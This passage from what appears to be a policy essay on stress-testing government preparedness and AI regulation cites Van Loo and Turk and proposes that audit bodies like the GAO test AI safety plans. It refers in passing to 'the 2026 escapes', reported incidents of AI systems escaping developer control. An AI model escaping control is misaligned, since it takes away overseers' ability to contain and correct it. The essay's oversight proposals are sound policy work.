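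However, the record of larger government exercises is poor. Only months before Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, officials rehearsed their response to a hurricane hitting the city, but the real response still went badly. Van Loo argues that agencies left to themselves often design tests that hide their failures, to save face. His remedies include making the tests compulsory, involving outsiders, using more imaginative scenarios and attaching consequences to the results.

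The outside testers of AI safety plans could come from a legislature's own audit body, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reports to Congress. Their work would also help Congress supervise the agencies to which it gives power. The GAO could not easily expose delay by Congress itself, so an independent research group might have to test for that. Legislators would be free to ignore the findings.

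Legislators could also test AI rules before they take effect. Turk's *Stress Testing the Banking Agencies* (2020) proposes, according to Van Loo, using stress tests to examine the rules that financial regulators write. Legislators could similarly check whether a draft AI law would have required anyone to report the 2026 escapes, and how soon. They would need no new authority or access to developers' secrets, because the companies have already published accounts of the incidents. They could run the test while the bill was still in committee, when fixing a gap would take only an amendment.
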